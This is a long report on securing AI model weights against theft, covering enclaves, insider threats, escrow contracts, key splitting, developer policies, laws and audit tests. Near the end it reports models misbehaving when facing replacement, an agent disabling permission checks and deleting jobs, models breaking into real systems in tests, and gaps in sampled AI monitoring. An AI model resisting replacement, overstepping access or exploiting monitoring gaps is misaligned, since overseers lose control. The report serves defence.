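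Chipmakers sometimes fix flaws that they consider out of scope. In December 2025 AMD released updates for a different flaw that also needed physical access (AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). But a developer can't count on such fixes. RAND's two highest levels call for enclaves with protection against physical attacks, and products whose makers treat those attacks as out of scope don't meet that requirement by themselves.

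Confidential computing therefore shifts the risk from people who can log in to a machine to people who can open its case. That is still a large gain, because an administrator can work from anywhere, while a technician has to be in the room, where cameras, locked racks and a second person can stop them. These attacks make it more important to follow the SL5 draft's rule of two authorised people in the room and to check machines that come back from repair.

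A stolen attestation key weakens the protection for every other server. If the key service accepts any genuine chip of the right model, a thief could extract an attestation key from a machine the developer has never owned and use it to request the weights. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping a list of the individual chips it has installed and accepting only those. It should also be able to remove a chip from the list within minutes when a seal is broken or a server goes missing.

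### Weights in a customer's building

Banks, hospitals and governments often want a model on their own premises so that their data stays there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list on-premises deployment among the uses of confidential computing. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes how the developer would ship the model as an encrypted package that stays useless until it reaches a verified enclave. The developer can keep control of the key service and refuse to release the key at the next restart if the customer stops paying or breaks the terms.

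This would improve on Mistral's arrangement, under which an employee of an early customer leaked a complete copy of the model. Suppose 200 of a customer's staff can log in to the server, and five of them can also enter the room that houses it. Under the scheme, the 195 who can only log in would no longer have the opportunity to copy the model.

The other five have no time limit, because the customer owns the cameras and employs the guards, and could itself be the thief or be ordered by its government to cooperate. Refusing the key at the next restart would be too late, since anyone who has already copied the weights can run them without permission. A locked cage with the developer's own alarm inside would help, but only if the developer can get staff there quickly.

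Given the 2025 attacks, a developer should probably put a model in a building it doesn't control only if it could accept a determined customer stealing the model. That risk is reasonable for many smaller or older models. The developer could instead run its most capable model in its own data centre, on hardware reserved for the customer. This protects the customer's data from other tenants but won't satisfy a rule that the data must stay on the customer's site.

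### The insider who approves the software

An engineer at the developer could add a few lines to the loader that send out the decrypted weights in small pieces, then approve the new version. The hardware would report the correct fingerprint, and the key service would find it on the approved list and release the key. The hardware identifies the program but doesn't check what it does with the weights, so anyone who can approve software without a second person's agreement has as much power as someone who holds the key.

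The engineer could plant a bug for somebody to exploit later, or use a tampered library, without writing any obviously hostile code. The loader's operating system, programming language and mathematical libraries come from outside, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise removing every piece the loader doesn't need. They also consider the build machine, which turns source code into the finished program, an especially attractive target because code inserted there never appears in the source that reviewers read.

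Reproducible builds deal with that last problem. Two people separately build the program from the same source and compare fingerprints, and nobody approves the program unless the fingerprints match. A match shows that the program was built from that source, unless both build machines were tampered with in the same way.

Joint signing prevents any one person from approving a version alone, because the key service accepts a version only if several people have signed it. As with a split key, requiring more signatures makes it much less likely that enough signers are corrupt, provided they are independent of one another.

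Honest signers can fail too. One who signs without reading adds no protection, and a careful one can miss a well-hidden flaw. If each reviewer spots the flaw half the time, two independent reviewers catch it 75% of the time and three catch it 88%. Changes to the key service's policy, its software and the list of signers must require the same number of signatures, because otherwise the thief will change one of those instead.

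Frequent updates make this harder, because each patch produces a new fingerprint that somebody has to review. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect a good loader to need few changes, but the low slowdowns measured on Blackwell depended on recent patches to large serving programs. A company might do better to accept a 5% or 10% loss of speed and approve a new version every few months than to approve one every week.

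A public log adds a record that the signers can't quietly revise. Each entry contains the fingerprints of an approved version and of the previous entry, so altering or deleting an old entry changes all the later ones. The key service releases keys only to versions in the log. Even if enough signers collude to approve a hostile version, they have to publish its fingerprint, and colleagues may notice an unplanned release. The engineering site sysdesign-wiki recommends that somebody independent of the operator run such a log, and outsiders should compare copies in case the operator shows different people different versions of the log.

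By itself, the log only helps to detect a theft afterwards. It can help to prevent one if the key service waits, say, 48 hours before honouring a new entry, so that a signer or an outside observer has time to object. Removing a version should take effect at once and need only one signer, because a delay would leave a known flaw open to attack. A malicious signer could then shut the service down but not steal the weights.

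Outsiders can compare a fingerprint with the program only if they can see the source code. Publishing a simple loader reveals very little, since the architecture arrives encrypted along with the weights. But a heavily tuned serving program may contain some of the algorithmic insights that the company keeps in compartments. The company can then show the source to a few outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement and include their signatures in the required number.

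## Depositing code and weights with an escrow agent

A business that relies on another company's model may lose access to it if the developer goes bankrupt or drops the product. The usual protection is software escrow. The developer gives a copy of the product's source code and documentation to a neutral company, the escrow agent, which releases it to the customer only if agreed events occur. Escrow does not help the developer keep its secrets, and it gives the developer another copy to guard, at a site someone else runs.

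### A typical contract

Iron Mountain, a US storage company, has a standard three-party escrow contract. Louisiana's Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget (2018) included a 2016 version in its papers on a state contract for video poker software. The developer must make the first deposit, describe it accurately and update it as often as its contract with the customer requires. Iron Mountain compares the deposit with the description but has no duty to check that it is complete or works. The customer has to keep track of updates, unless somebody pays $450 a year for half-yearly reminders to the developer. The basic service costs $4,575 in the first year and $2,000 a year after that.

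Escrow for software that runs in the cloud has to cover more than source code. Under Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* (2021), the developer also deposits the passwords, keys and login tokens that give full access to its cloud accounts, and sends new ones after every change. The agent may log in to check that they work. For an AI company, this would give the agent permanent administrator access to the servers that hold the weights. Under RAND's third level of protection, even the company's own administrators may not have permanent access to those servers. The developer could instead deposit the login to a disabled account, but somebody would have to be able to enable it after the developer collapsed.

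Bank regulators encourage escrow but don't require it. The US Federal Reserve's *Interagency guidance on third party relationships* tells banks that buy software to consider an escrow agreement, for example in case the supplier becomes insolvent. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority supervises banks and insurers. Its *Outsourcing and third party risk management* mentions escrow as a temporary measure that lets a firm keep using a technology while it moves to an alternative. The EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, known as DORA, requires plans for leaving a supplier. Unified Compliance, which catalogues regulatory duties, quotes DORA's rule that firms must document these plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. A bank that relied on an untested deposit would struggle to meet that rule.

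Lawyers disagree about how much escrow is worth. Mezrich, in *Source Code Escrow*, doubted that customers need it, partly because agents rarely release anything. SCL's *Investing in business continuity* argues that adequate arrangements could often have spared customers the cost of new licences, consultants and retraining, though it acknowledges that some arrangements have failed. A customer can reasonably pay $2,000 a year for protection it will probably never use. Escrow's value to the developer is harder to judge, because a theft from the vault could cost the developer far more than the fees.

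### Testing a deposit by rebuilding the product

A deposit can be useless without anyone noticing. A missing library or password may come to light only after the people who could have supplied it have left. Iron Mountain therefore sells tests of increasing depth:

- The file list test ($2,750) checks that the files are readable and free of viruses.
- Level 1 ($5,250 or more) checks for build instructions and lists the software and hardware that a rebuild would need.
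- Level 2 recreates the developer's working environment and builds the program from the deposited source.
- Level 3 compares the result, bit for bit, with the program that the customer actually uses.
- Level 4 installs the program and runs functional tests that the parties have agreed in advance.

Only the last three tests show that someone other than the developer can rebuild the product. Level 3 also detects when a developer has deposited an old version. All of these tests give more people access to the deposit, and Iron Mountain may hire a subcontractor to do the work. The PRA warns that testing an exit plan can increase risks such as data theft.

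### Release, objection and arbitration

Iron Mountain's contract lists four release conditions: a breach of contract that forces the customer to take over the developer's work, the developer's failure to keep operating as a business, the appointment of a receiver or similar official, and bankruptcy. SourceFile (2000), an escrow company, used a broader condition that covered any event showing "with reasonable certainty" that the developer could not or would not meet its obligations, including fixing defects. Such broad wording helps the customer but makes disputes more likely.

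Iron Mountain's release procedure has four steps:

- The customer asks for the deposit.
- Iron Mountain notifies the developer within five business days.
- The developer has 20 business days to reply with a signed letter stating that the condition has not occurred or that it has fixed the problem.
- If no letter arrives, Iron Mountain may release the deposit. If one does, it keeps the deposit until the parties agree, an arbitrator decides or a court issues an order.

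For arbitration, each side appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a third, who decides the case. Each side may submit up to ten pages, and the hearing can last at most two days. Escrow London gives the developer ten business days to object. A single arbitrator then decides from documents alone whether the release condition existed.

Under Iron Mountain's terms, the customer may wait five weeks for the deposit even if no one objects. If creditors force the developer into bankruptcy, the customer may also have to wait 60 days to see whether a court dismisses the case. A bank that uses a model every day therefore needs another way to keep operating during the first weeks.

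Bankruptcy law can also interfere. In 1985 a US appeals court let a bankrupt company cancel a technology licence, so its customer Lubrizol lost the right to use the technology. Congress responded with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets a licensee keep its rights. Both contracts refer to this section, but it covers only rights that existed before the bankruptcy. The National Law Review therefore recommends granting the licence when the contract is signed instead of promising one for later.

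The procedure treats the developer's silence as consent, a weakness that matters more for model weights than for poker software. Iron Mountain sends its notice to the last address it has, the notice counts as delivered even if nobody collects it, and Iron Mountain need not check whether the customer's claim is true. If the developer's named contact has left and nobody has updated the address, a dishonest employee authorised to act for the customer could obtain the deposit in about five weeks with one false request. For weights, the developer should name several contacts, and the agent should release the deposit only on evidence it can check itself, such as a bankruptcy filing or an arbitrator's decision.

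### What an AI deposit needs

With ordinary software, a programmer can turn the source code back into a working product in minutes or hours. With an AI model, the code alone yields an untrained network. The customer would have to repeat the training and would get a different model, because the result depends on the data and on random choices made during training. To restore the service, the customer needs all of these:

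- the weights of the exact version it uses, and the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers that the model reads
- the code that loads and runs the model, with the version of every library
- the standing instructions added to each prompt, the safety filters, and any database in which the service looks things up
- the number and type of chips, and how to divide the model among them
- a set of test questions with the answers the live service gave

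The hardware can be the hardest item to get. A 1 TB model needs about eight NVIDIA B200 chips, and a customer that has never run its own AI servers can't start doing so in a week. The parties should name a hosting company in advance and pay it to keep capacity available.

To correct or retrain the model later, the customer would also need the training data and the pipeline that prepares it. Depositing them gives the escrow agent the developer's most valuable know-how, and part of the data may belong to others. (Escrow London requires written consent from the owners of any third-party code.) A customer that only needs a year or two to switch to another supplier can manage without the pipeline, so the developer has good reason to insist on leaving it out of the deposit.

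Deposits of models also go out of date quickly. If a developer updates its model every month but its deposit only every six months, five out of six versions never reach the agent. Frequent deposits are awkward because a tight cap on outgoing data forces the developer to send the weights on disks. Under Iron Mountain's contract, the developer sends physical deposits by commercial courier and Iron Mountain disclaims responsibility for anything the courier loses, so developers should encrypt weights before sending them this way.

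The deposit tests need changes too. The agent can compare a fingerprint of the deposited weight file with one from the live servers, and the two must match exactly. The model's answers may not match exactly, because different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the agent can compare scores on the test questions instead. If the live service gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, a correct deposit should score roughly between 77.5% and 82.5%. A damaged copy or a missing prompt will often push the score well outside that range.

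### Who holds the key

Iron Mountain's contract limits liability for most failures to one year's fees. At $2,000, that is a tiny fraction of the estimated $78 million that GPT-4 cost to train. The limit doesn't apply to proven gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but even then, compensation wouldn't undo the theft of the weights. A developer therefore has to design the deposit so that anyone who steals it from the agent can't read it.

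The depositor can encrypt the file and keep the key from the agent, either by giving it to one other holder or by splitting it among several. This comparison of the designs assumes that each holder has a 2% chance per year of letting a thief get what it holds and a 5% chance of failing to produce it when asked. Both figures are invented, and the failures are assumed to be independent. In the designs where the key isn't split, only the agent has the file. In the 2-of-3 designs, every holder has a copy of the encrypted file and one share of the key.

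| Design | Theft in a year | Release fails, developer helps | Release fails, developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copy with the agent | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Encrypted, developer keeps the key | 0.04% | 9.8% | 100% |
| Encrypted, law firm keeps the key | 0.04% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 2-of-3: developer, agent, law firm | 0.12% | 0.7% | 9.8% |
| 2-of-3: agent, law firm, auditor | 0.12% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

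Encrypting the deposit and storing the key separately cuts the risk of theft fiftyfold. But if only the developer holds the key, this defeats the purpose of escrow, because the customer will need the key when the developer has collapsed or is refusing to cooperate.

The key is split among the developer, the agent and the law firm so that any two of them can open the deposit, but no single holder can open it or block a release. The developer usually has the weights already, so a theft involving its share matters mainly when the employee who keeps that share has no access to the weights. If the agent and the law firm collude, they can sell the model without the developer's knowledge. Any two holders can also block a release by withholding their shares, so a developer that wants to cheat its customer needs only one accomplice, and needs none if the law firm has lost its smart card.

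If the developer refuses to provide its share, the 2-of-3 scheme becomes 2-of-2, because the escrow agent and the law firm must both deliver theirs. Giving the developer's share to an independent auditor cuts the chance of a failed release in that case from 9.8% to 0.7%. The developer loses no veto, because the agent and the law firm never needed its share. A scheme that always requires the developer's share would stop thieves at the escrow agent, but it would also let the developer block a legitimate release and leave customers unprotected if the developer no longer existed.

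The holders must also decide separately whether a release condition has occurred. If the law firm inserts its card whenever the agent says so, a single dishonest employee of the agent can open the deposit. Each holder should examine the evidence itself and contact the developer through its own channel.

Iron Mountain's standard terms rule out this arrangement because they require the developer to deposit the keys along with any encrypted material. A developer would have to negotiate a custom contract, which costs an extra $750 on the price list. It would also have to arrange the tests differently. The agent's staff could come to the developer's site and watch the model load and answer the test questions, then watch the developer encrypt the same file and split its key. They would leave with only the encrypted file and its fingerprint.

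After a release, the customer normally has the full weights, protected by its promise to keep them confidential. That kind of protection failed when LLaMA leaked. A safer contract would release the model to a hosting company that runs it in a verified enclave and gives the customer only API access. This matters especially when many customers share one deposit, because a dispute with one of them could otherwise give that customer the complete model while the developer is still in business.

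### Key escrow and the objection of 1997

Key escrow means depositing a decryption key, or the means to recover one, with a third party. The term became popular through the Clipper chip, part of a 1993 US government plan to encrypt telephone calls while keeping the means to decrypt them. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997), a report on such plans by eleven cryptographers and security experts, concluded that systems with key recovery are inherently less secure, more costly and harder to use than similar systems without it.

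Their argument starts from two features of every such system: a second route to the data, outside the owner's control, and a very sensitive key, or collection of keys, that somebody must protect for a long time. The second route gives dishonest or blackmailed staff a way to abuse their position. The store of keys attracts attackers because a single theft could unlock many customers' data. Splitting the keys reduces these risks, but it at least doubles the cost of the agents, and the system that reassembles the key becomes a new point of attack.

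Suppose 20 developers each deposit their model's weights in a separate vault with a 1% yearly chance of a break-in. On average, one model is stolen every five years. If all 20 share one vault with the same 1% chance, the average number of models stolen per year doesn't change, but a single break-in exposes all 20. The shared vault's chance of a break-in would probably be higher than 1%, because a state would spend far more to steal 20 frontier models than one.

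Other parts of the argument depend on what governments wanted, which was secret access within two hours, around the clock. More than 17,000 US law-enforcement bodies might have asked for keys. Secret access also removes the owner's vigilance, which Abelson and colleagues considered the first line of defence against misuse. A commercial escrow agent serves a few named parties, takes weeks to release a deposit and has to notify the developer first. A developer that agreed to faster releases without notice, perhaps to satisfy an impatient customer, would bring back much of the danger.

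Abelson and colleagues also accepted that owners sometimes need to recover keys. A company that loses the only key to stored data it can't recreate loses the data, much as the IACR lost its election result. They listed several remedies, including sharing the key among several people and keeping backups, and said the best choice depends on the user. They thought recovery within a business works best under local control, among people who know one another. They saw no reason to recover signature keys, which an owner can cancel and replace, or keys for live communications, because the parties can agree on a new one. An AI developer should therefore deposit the key to its archived weights, but never the keys that approve code for its enclaves.

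### Deposits with public bodies

A government or an international body might want custody of frontier weights to make a developer or a rival state keep a promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a related idea, in which the US would deposit money, other assets or possibly computing power with a third party and get them back only if it kept its commitments on AI. One serious problem it identifies is that an amount small enough to be politically acceptable may be trivial beside the gains from powerful AI. Another is that a US with such AI might take the assets back, though the third party might be able to destroy them as soon as it noticed the attempt.

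Weights would make a poor pledge because the depositor still has the original, so destroying the deposited copy would not punish the depositor. The deposit would work as a pledge only if the depositor proved that it had deleted every other copy, and nobody can prove that a file has no hidden copies.

Custody makes more sense for checking how a developer uses its model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining the weights to a few data centres, so that inspectors can monitor all use of the model and another party can verify the security against insiders. A public vault would add one more site to inspect and a new group of insiders. *AI Security Priorities* proposes secure weight modules, which could similarly support commitments about who may use a model. The modules would not require a second copy of the weights, but somebody would have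 to build them first.

Some checks need only a fingerprint of the weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposed a public trust that would supply training data and verify that developers used nothing else. The trust would send a fingerprint of the finished weights to the developer's cloud company, which would confirm that the developer was deploying the same file. A fingerprint is about 32 bytes and is useless to a thief. The method relies on a trustworthy cloud company, and it fails if the developer uses its own hardware and nobody else has access to the weights.

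When a public body holds something sensitive, judicial oversight matters as much as cryptography. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about a proposed system in China that would let the state trace an AI agent to the person behind it. The paper concedes that splitting control among several holders resists abuse better than state escrow, and it advises against escrow altogether unless judges can be shown to constrain the authority in charge. The same test suits model weights, because a state that can order its own depository to release them has access to the model whatever the deposit agreement provides.

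### Keeping retired models

Some developers now have reasons to keep old weights indefinitely. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and every future model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists (quoted in Haggstrom, *On model weight preservation*). Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives several reasons, including evidence from its tests that some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement, the interests of users and researchers, and the possible welfare of the models. On welfare, Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* calls the promise a good precedent but doubts that storing weights does much good directly. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model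 deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

Storage is cheap, since three copies each of ten retired 1 TB models fit on two 20 TB disks. Security costs more, because a model can be stolen for as long as it is kept. If the chance of theft is 0.5% a year (again an invented figure), it is about 10% over 20 years. Most models lose their commercial value long before then. But a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon remains dangerous even after newer models surpass it, so it still needs protection after it is retired.

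An archive needs upkeep. If its key is split, the holders have to keep refreshing their shares, and somebody has to move the files to new disks every few years. The company also has to preserve the software that runs the model, because researchers in 2045 will have little use for a weight file that no available program can load. A promise to keep the archive for the company's lifetime doesn't settle who takes it if the company fails. The company could deposit the archive with an escrow agent, who would release it to a museum or a research institute if the company dissolved.

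### Inspection under court supervision

A lawsuit can force a developer to show its code to an opponent without giving them a copy. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, where xAI sued Li, publishes a model order for cases involving highly sensitive information. Under this order, the owner puts the code on a computer with no network connection in a secured room, often at its lawyers' office. The other side's lawyers and approved experts can read and search the code there but may not copy it to any device, and the owner may watch to make sure they don't. They can request printouts of limited portions, which they must lock away, and they must record who has seen the code.

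These rules protect a large body of code much better than a short secret. If the parties agree on a limit of 500 printed pages with 50 lines each, the experts can take away 25,000 lines, or 2.5% of a million-line program. But a valuable training method may fit on 20 pages, and an expert can remember its main idea without printing anything. The choice of expert therefore matters more than the page limit, and a developer should object to anyone who also advises a competitor.

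Resolving a dispute about a model's behaviour rarely requires the weight file. An expert can question the model on a server the developer controls and record the answers, much as the developer's own researchers do.

An escrow deposit gives the opponent a second party from which to seek the code and weights. If a court orders Iron Mountain to disclose a deposit, Iron Mountain's contract requires it to tell the developer and the customer, unless the law forbids this, and then allows it to comply. The developer or the customer has to challenge the order at its own expense, and neither would know about the order if it were secret. An agent that holds an encrypted file and one share of a 2-of-3 key can't decrypt the weights alone, so the court would also have to order the holder of another share to cooperate.

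## Checking what a developer has actually put in place

A court can order a developer to show its code to an opposing party's expert. Auditors, regulators and board members usually start with only the developer's published safety policy. The most useful thing to look for in it is the list of attackers the developer doesn't promise to stop.

### How Anthropic reworded its promise in May 2025

Anthropic keeps its old policies online with a log of changes, so its wording is easy to trace. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties stricter protection to more capable models. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, lists the attackers that security at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) should stop, including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, "internal employees" and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten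 non-state groups with comparable resources.

A footnote to "internal employees" excludes many of them, namely the "sophisticated" insiders described earlier, who can access the weights, and any insider a state has compromised. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

| Insider | Before 14 May 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| No access to systems that process weights, acting alone | Covered | Covered |
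| Has or can request such access, acting alone | Covered | Excluded |
| Compromised by a state | Excluded only if "highly sophisticated" | Excluded |

Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a "minor revision". Eight days after it took effect, the company released Claude Opus 4 under the standard. Critics objected that the company had weakened the standard just before having to meet it.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log. For biological and similar weapons, it worried most about many people getting an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to the risk. For models that can automate AI research, it worried mainly that the AI might sabotage the company from within, which requires no theft.

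The argument about weapons is incomplete because a thief can also publish the weights. If one employee posts them online, everyone who can run the model gets it without safeguards, as the LLaMA leak showed. Anthropic can't recall the published weights the way it can patch a jailbreak.

The number of people with access matters too. If each has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak is 5% with 50 people and 95% with 3,000. Outside readers' guesses at the number span that whole range, partly because the footnote doesn't define "systems that process model weights". It is also unclear whether a cloud provider's technicians count as insiders. An auditor should first ask for the number and the definition used to count it.

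In 2025 Anthropic justified the exclusion by arguing that its models didn't warrant protection against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. In its February 2026 risk report it gave a different reason, writing that stopping these groups would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The two statements can both be true, but a board should ask which one the company now relies on, because the 2025 argument gets weaker as models become more dangerous. Both groups were still out of scope in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the next report. In that report, Anthropic added that no frontier developer met the higher bar.

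Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that, once AI can automate the work of research teams, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees with "maximal levels of access", including the chief executive, could not do much more catastrophic harm. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own, but its plan for that stage includes collecting logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems.

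### What the other developers promise

Other large developers have published similar policies, mostly with less detail about attackers.

| Developer and policy | Attackers it aims to stop | Position on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | No graded list. Controls for models of "High" capability include minimal access rights and outside audits | No line between insiders covered and insiders left out |
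| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | RAND's second level for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and its third or fourth for models that speed up or automate AI research | Beyond the target at the second level, because RAND puts insiders in its third grade of attacker |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | "Hacking or exfiltration", by nobody in particular | No separate treatment, though only a small group may have access to high-risk models |
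| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | A motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state | Not stated |

xAI's wording could cover a departing engineer or only an outsider. The difference matters, because its security team found Li's alleged copying in the same month. Google DeepMind's policy is the easiest to test, since RAND has described what each level requires.

Developers revise these documents often. Anthropic alone issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. An auditor should therefore get the version in force on the day of the audit and a comparison with the previous version, and read the footnotes of both versions.

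### What the law requires

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, notes that voluntary policies of this kind have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The American laws therefore hold a developer largely to a document it writes itself.

SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they use cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers "by internal or external parties". The law sets no minimum level of security and doesn't require an outside audit. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury.

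New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits, but only from 2028. So at the end of 2026, an American developer that has promised little about insiders is probably within the law as long as it does what it promised.

The European rules go further. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The code requires signatories to name the attackers they defend against, which must include insiders. Its security measures include a register of every device and location that holds weights and a regular review of who can reach them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and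 security, and Meta refused. Anthropic's footnote excluding everybody who can get at the weights is hard to reconcile with a duty to defend against insiders, though the code leaves developers room to argue about what is appropriate. A regulator could usefully ask Anthropic how the two fit together.

### Six tests

A document can accurately describe a control that somebody has switched off. From May 2025 to April 2026, all the traffic from contractors who rate Anthropic's models, about 133 million exchanges, ran without the filters that block dangerous biological questions. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have caught, ai.rud.is reports. Contractors also exploited a flaw in one rating platform to get an access key and use models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters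 off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip. Nobody took any weights. But the filters are part of the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic announced in May 2025, and someone who read only the announcement could not have known that the filters were off for this traffic.

These tests show whether a measure works. An auditor can run all of them without ever holding a copy of the weights.

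| Test | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Count the copies, and the people who can export one | The inventory, the access system's own records and the results of an independent search | The search finds a copy that isn't in the inventory |
| Stage a theft by an insider | The plan, the raw logs and a timeline to the minute | The alarm comes after the file has left |
| Recover a split key with a holder missing | Start and finish times, recorded by a witness | The company chooses who is missing |
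| Try to cross a compartment boundary | A list of every account and AI agent used | Testers used only ordinary staff accounts |
| Rebuild the service from escrow | Every question the builders had to ask the developer | One of the developer's engineers helps out |
| Read the log of exceptions | The log and the live settings it should match | Exceptions without an owner or an end date |

**Copies and people.** Two independent searches can give an estimate of how many copies both have missed. Suppose the company's inventory lists 57 copies. The auditor scans storage for files of the right size or fingerprint and finds 50, of which 45 are in the inventory. The scan has therefore found 45 of the 57 listed copies, or 79%. If it finds unlisted copies at the same rate, the total is

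57 × 50 ÷ 45 ≈ 63

The inventory and the scan together account for 62 copies, so there is probably about one more that neither found. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The estimate is too low if some copies are hard for both searches to find, such as those on a disk in a drawer.

More people can usually export the weights than appear on the access list. Suppose 12 employees may request an export, another eight administrators can add names to the list, and another five engineers can change the program that enforces the second approval. The true count is 25, plus anyone at the cloud provider with similar powers. The auditor should take this count from the access system and compare it with the developer's figure for sophisticated insiders.

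In a staged theft, the company creates a file of random numbers with the same size, label and protection as the real weights, and an employee with genuine access tries to steal it. A lawyer and one or two executives know about the test, but the security team doesn't. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans to have outside experts simulate attacks, including insider threats, and to plant fake weights as bait. It called these descriptions non-binding, so an auditor should ask how many such tests took place and how they ended.

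At least one tester should have the kind of access that the policy excludes. If all the testers are basic insiders, a board learns nothing from the exercise about the people most able to steal the weights.

The auditor should score the test by how much data was lost before somebody stopped the transfer, because even a prompt alarm can come too late. If the security team takes six hours to stop a transfer running at 32 Mbit/s, the thief already has 86 GB. That is enough for a complete copy of a 1 TB model compressed 16-fold, which takes up only 63 GB.

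Stopping a few test attacks is only weak evidence that a developer's defences work. If testers make ten attempts and all fail, the true chance that an attempt succeeds could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 30 failures, the upper limit is about 10%. These figures assume that the attempts resemble real attacks and that nobody was expecting the tests.

With a 3-of-5 key, any three of the five holders can use their cards to recover the key. To test this, the auditor picks one holder at random that morning to count as absent, then times the recovery from the first phone call until somebody can read the file. Repeating the test with two holders missing is harder and more informative, because all three remaining cards have to work. Rehearsing with a test key shows that staff know the procedure, but not that the cards still hold shares of the real key, so the holders should open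 a real archived file on an offline machine at least once. The auditor should also watch two cards fail to open it, since a scheme that someone has quietly changed to 2-of-5 would pass every recovery test.

Testers should try to cross the compartment boundary by routes that a checker's script is likely to miss, such as asking a coding agent for another team's method, or phoning the help desk and claiming to have joined that team last week. It is also worth checking whether people who have changed teams kept access they should have lost. If 5% of them did, a random sample of 30 has a 21% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 60 has a 5% chance.

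To test the escrow deposit, the auditor gives it to engineers who have never worked for the developer and asks them to rebuild the version that customers are using that day. The engineers list everything they have to ask for, and the number of requests is roughly the number of items missing from the deposit.

Checking the **exceptions log** takes the least work of these tests, and is probably the best one for a board member with little time. Every security rule has exceptions, and each should have an owner, a reason and an end date. If the setting that switched off Anthropic's filters had expired every 90 days, somebody would have had to renew it three times in eleven months, with a reason each time. The most dangerous exceptions are the ones nobody entered in the log, so the auditor should start with a sample of live settings, look for those that depart from the rules, and check whether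 the log explains them.

### What outsiders have checked so far

Few results have been published, and most of those for Anthropic deal more with threats from AI systems than with human thieves. Anthropic (2025) had METR, a research group that tests AI models, review its assessment of whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic published METR's review with a partly redacted version of the assessment and described the exercise as a pilot of a possible accountability process.

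The closest thing to a practical test took place in February and March 2026. According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors AI use inside Anthropic and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since patched. Such weaknesses also matter for theft by human insiders, because an employee could have an AI agent do the copying.

The blog's account of the August risk report also shows why an auditor should ask how much traffic is monitored. Anthropic checks all the output of its most common agent tools with one monitor, but checks only 0.2% of some other internal traffic. If an agent makes 100 suspicious requests on such a channel, the chance that the monitor reads at least one is 18%. The chance reaches about 50% after about 350 requests, and the monitor must still recognise that what it reads is suspicious.

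In one case, an employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how people noticed. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. If a developer reports seeing no suspicious activity, the auditor needs to know which systems the developer was monitoring.

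Developers also have to read the records they keep. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models broke into real computer systems during tests. The earliest happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. An auditor can ask when the developer last searched each log and what prompted the search.

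About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance with its policy. The review covers only procedure and excludes "substantive outcomes". The reviewer can confirm that a risk report came out on time and went to the board, but the board can't tell from a clean result whether an engineer could steal the weights.

### Publishing details without helping a thief

A developer has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A list of unrepaired holes would help attackers, and a published description can also end up in the training data of future AI models. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic withheld the specific weaknesses of its monitoring system partly to keep them out of training data.

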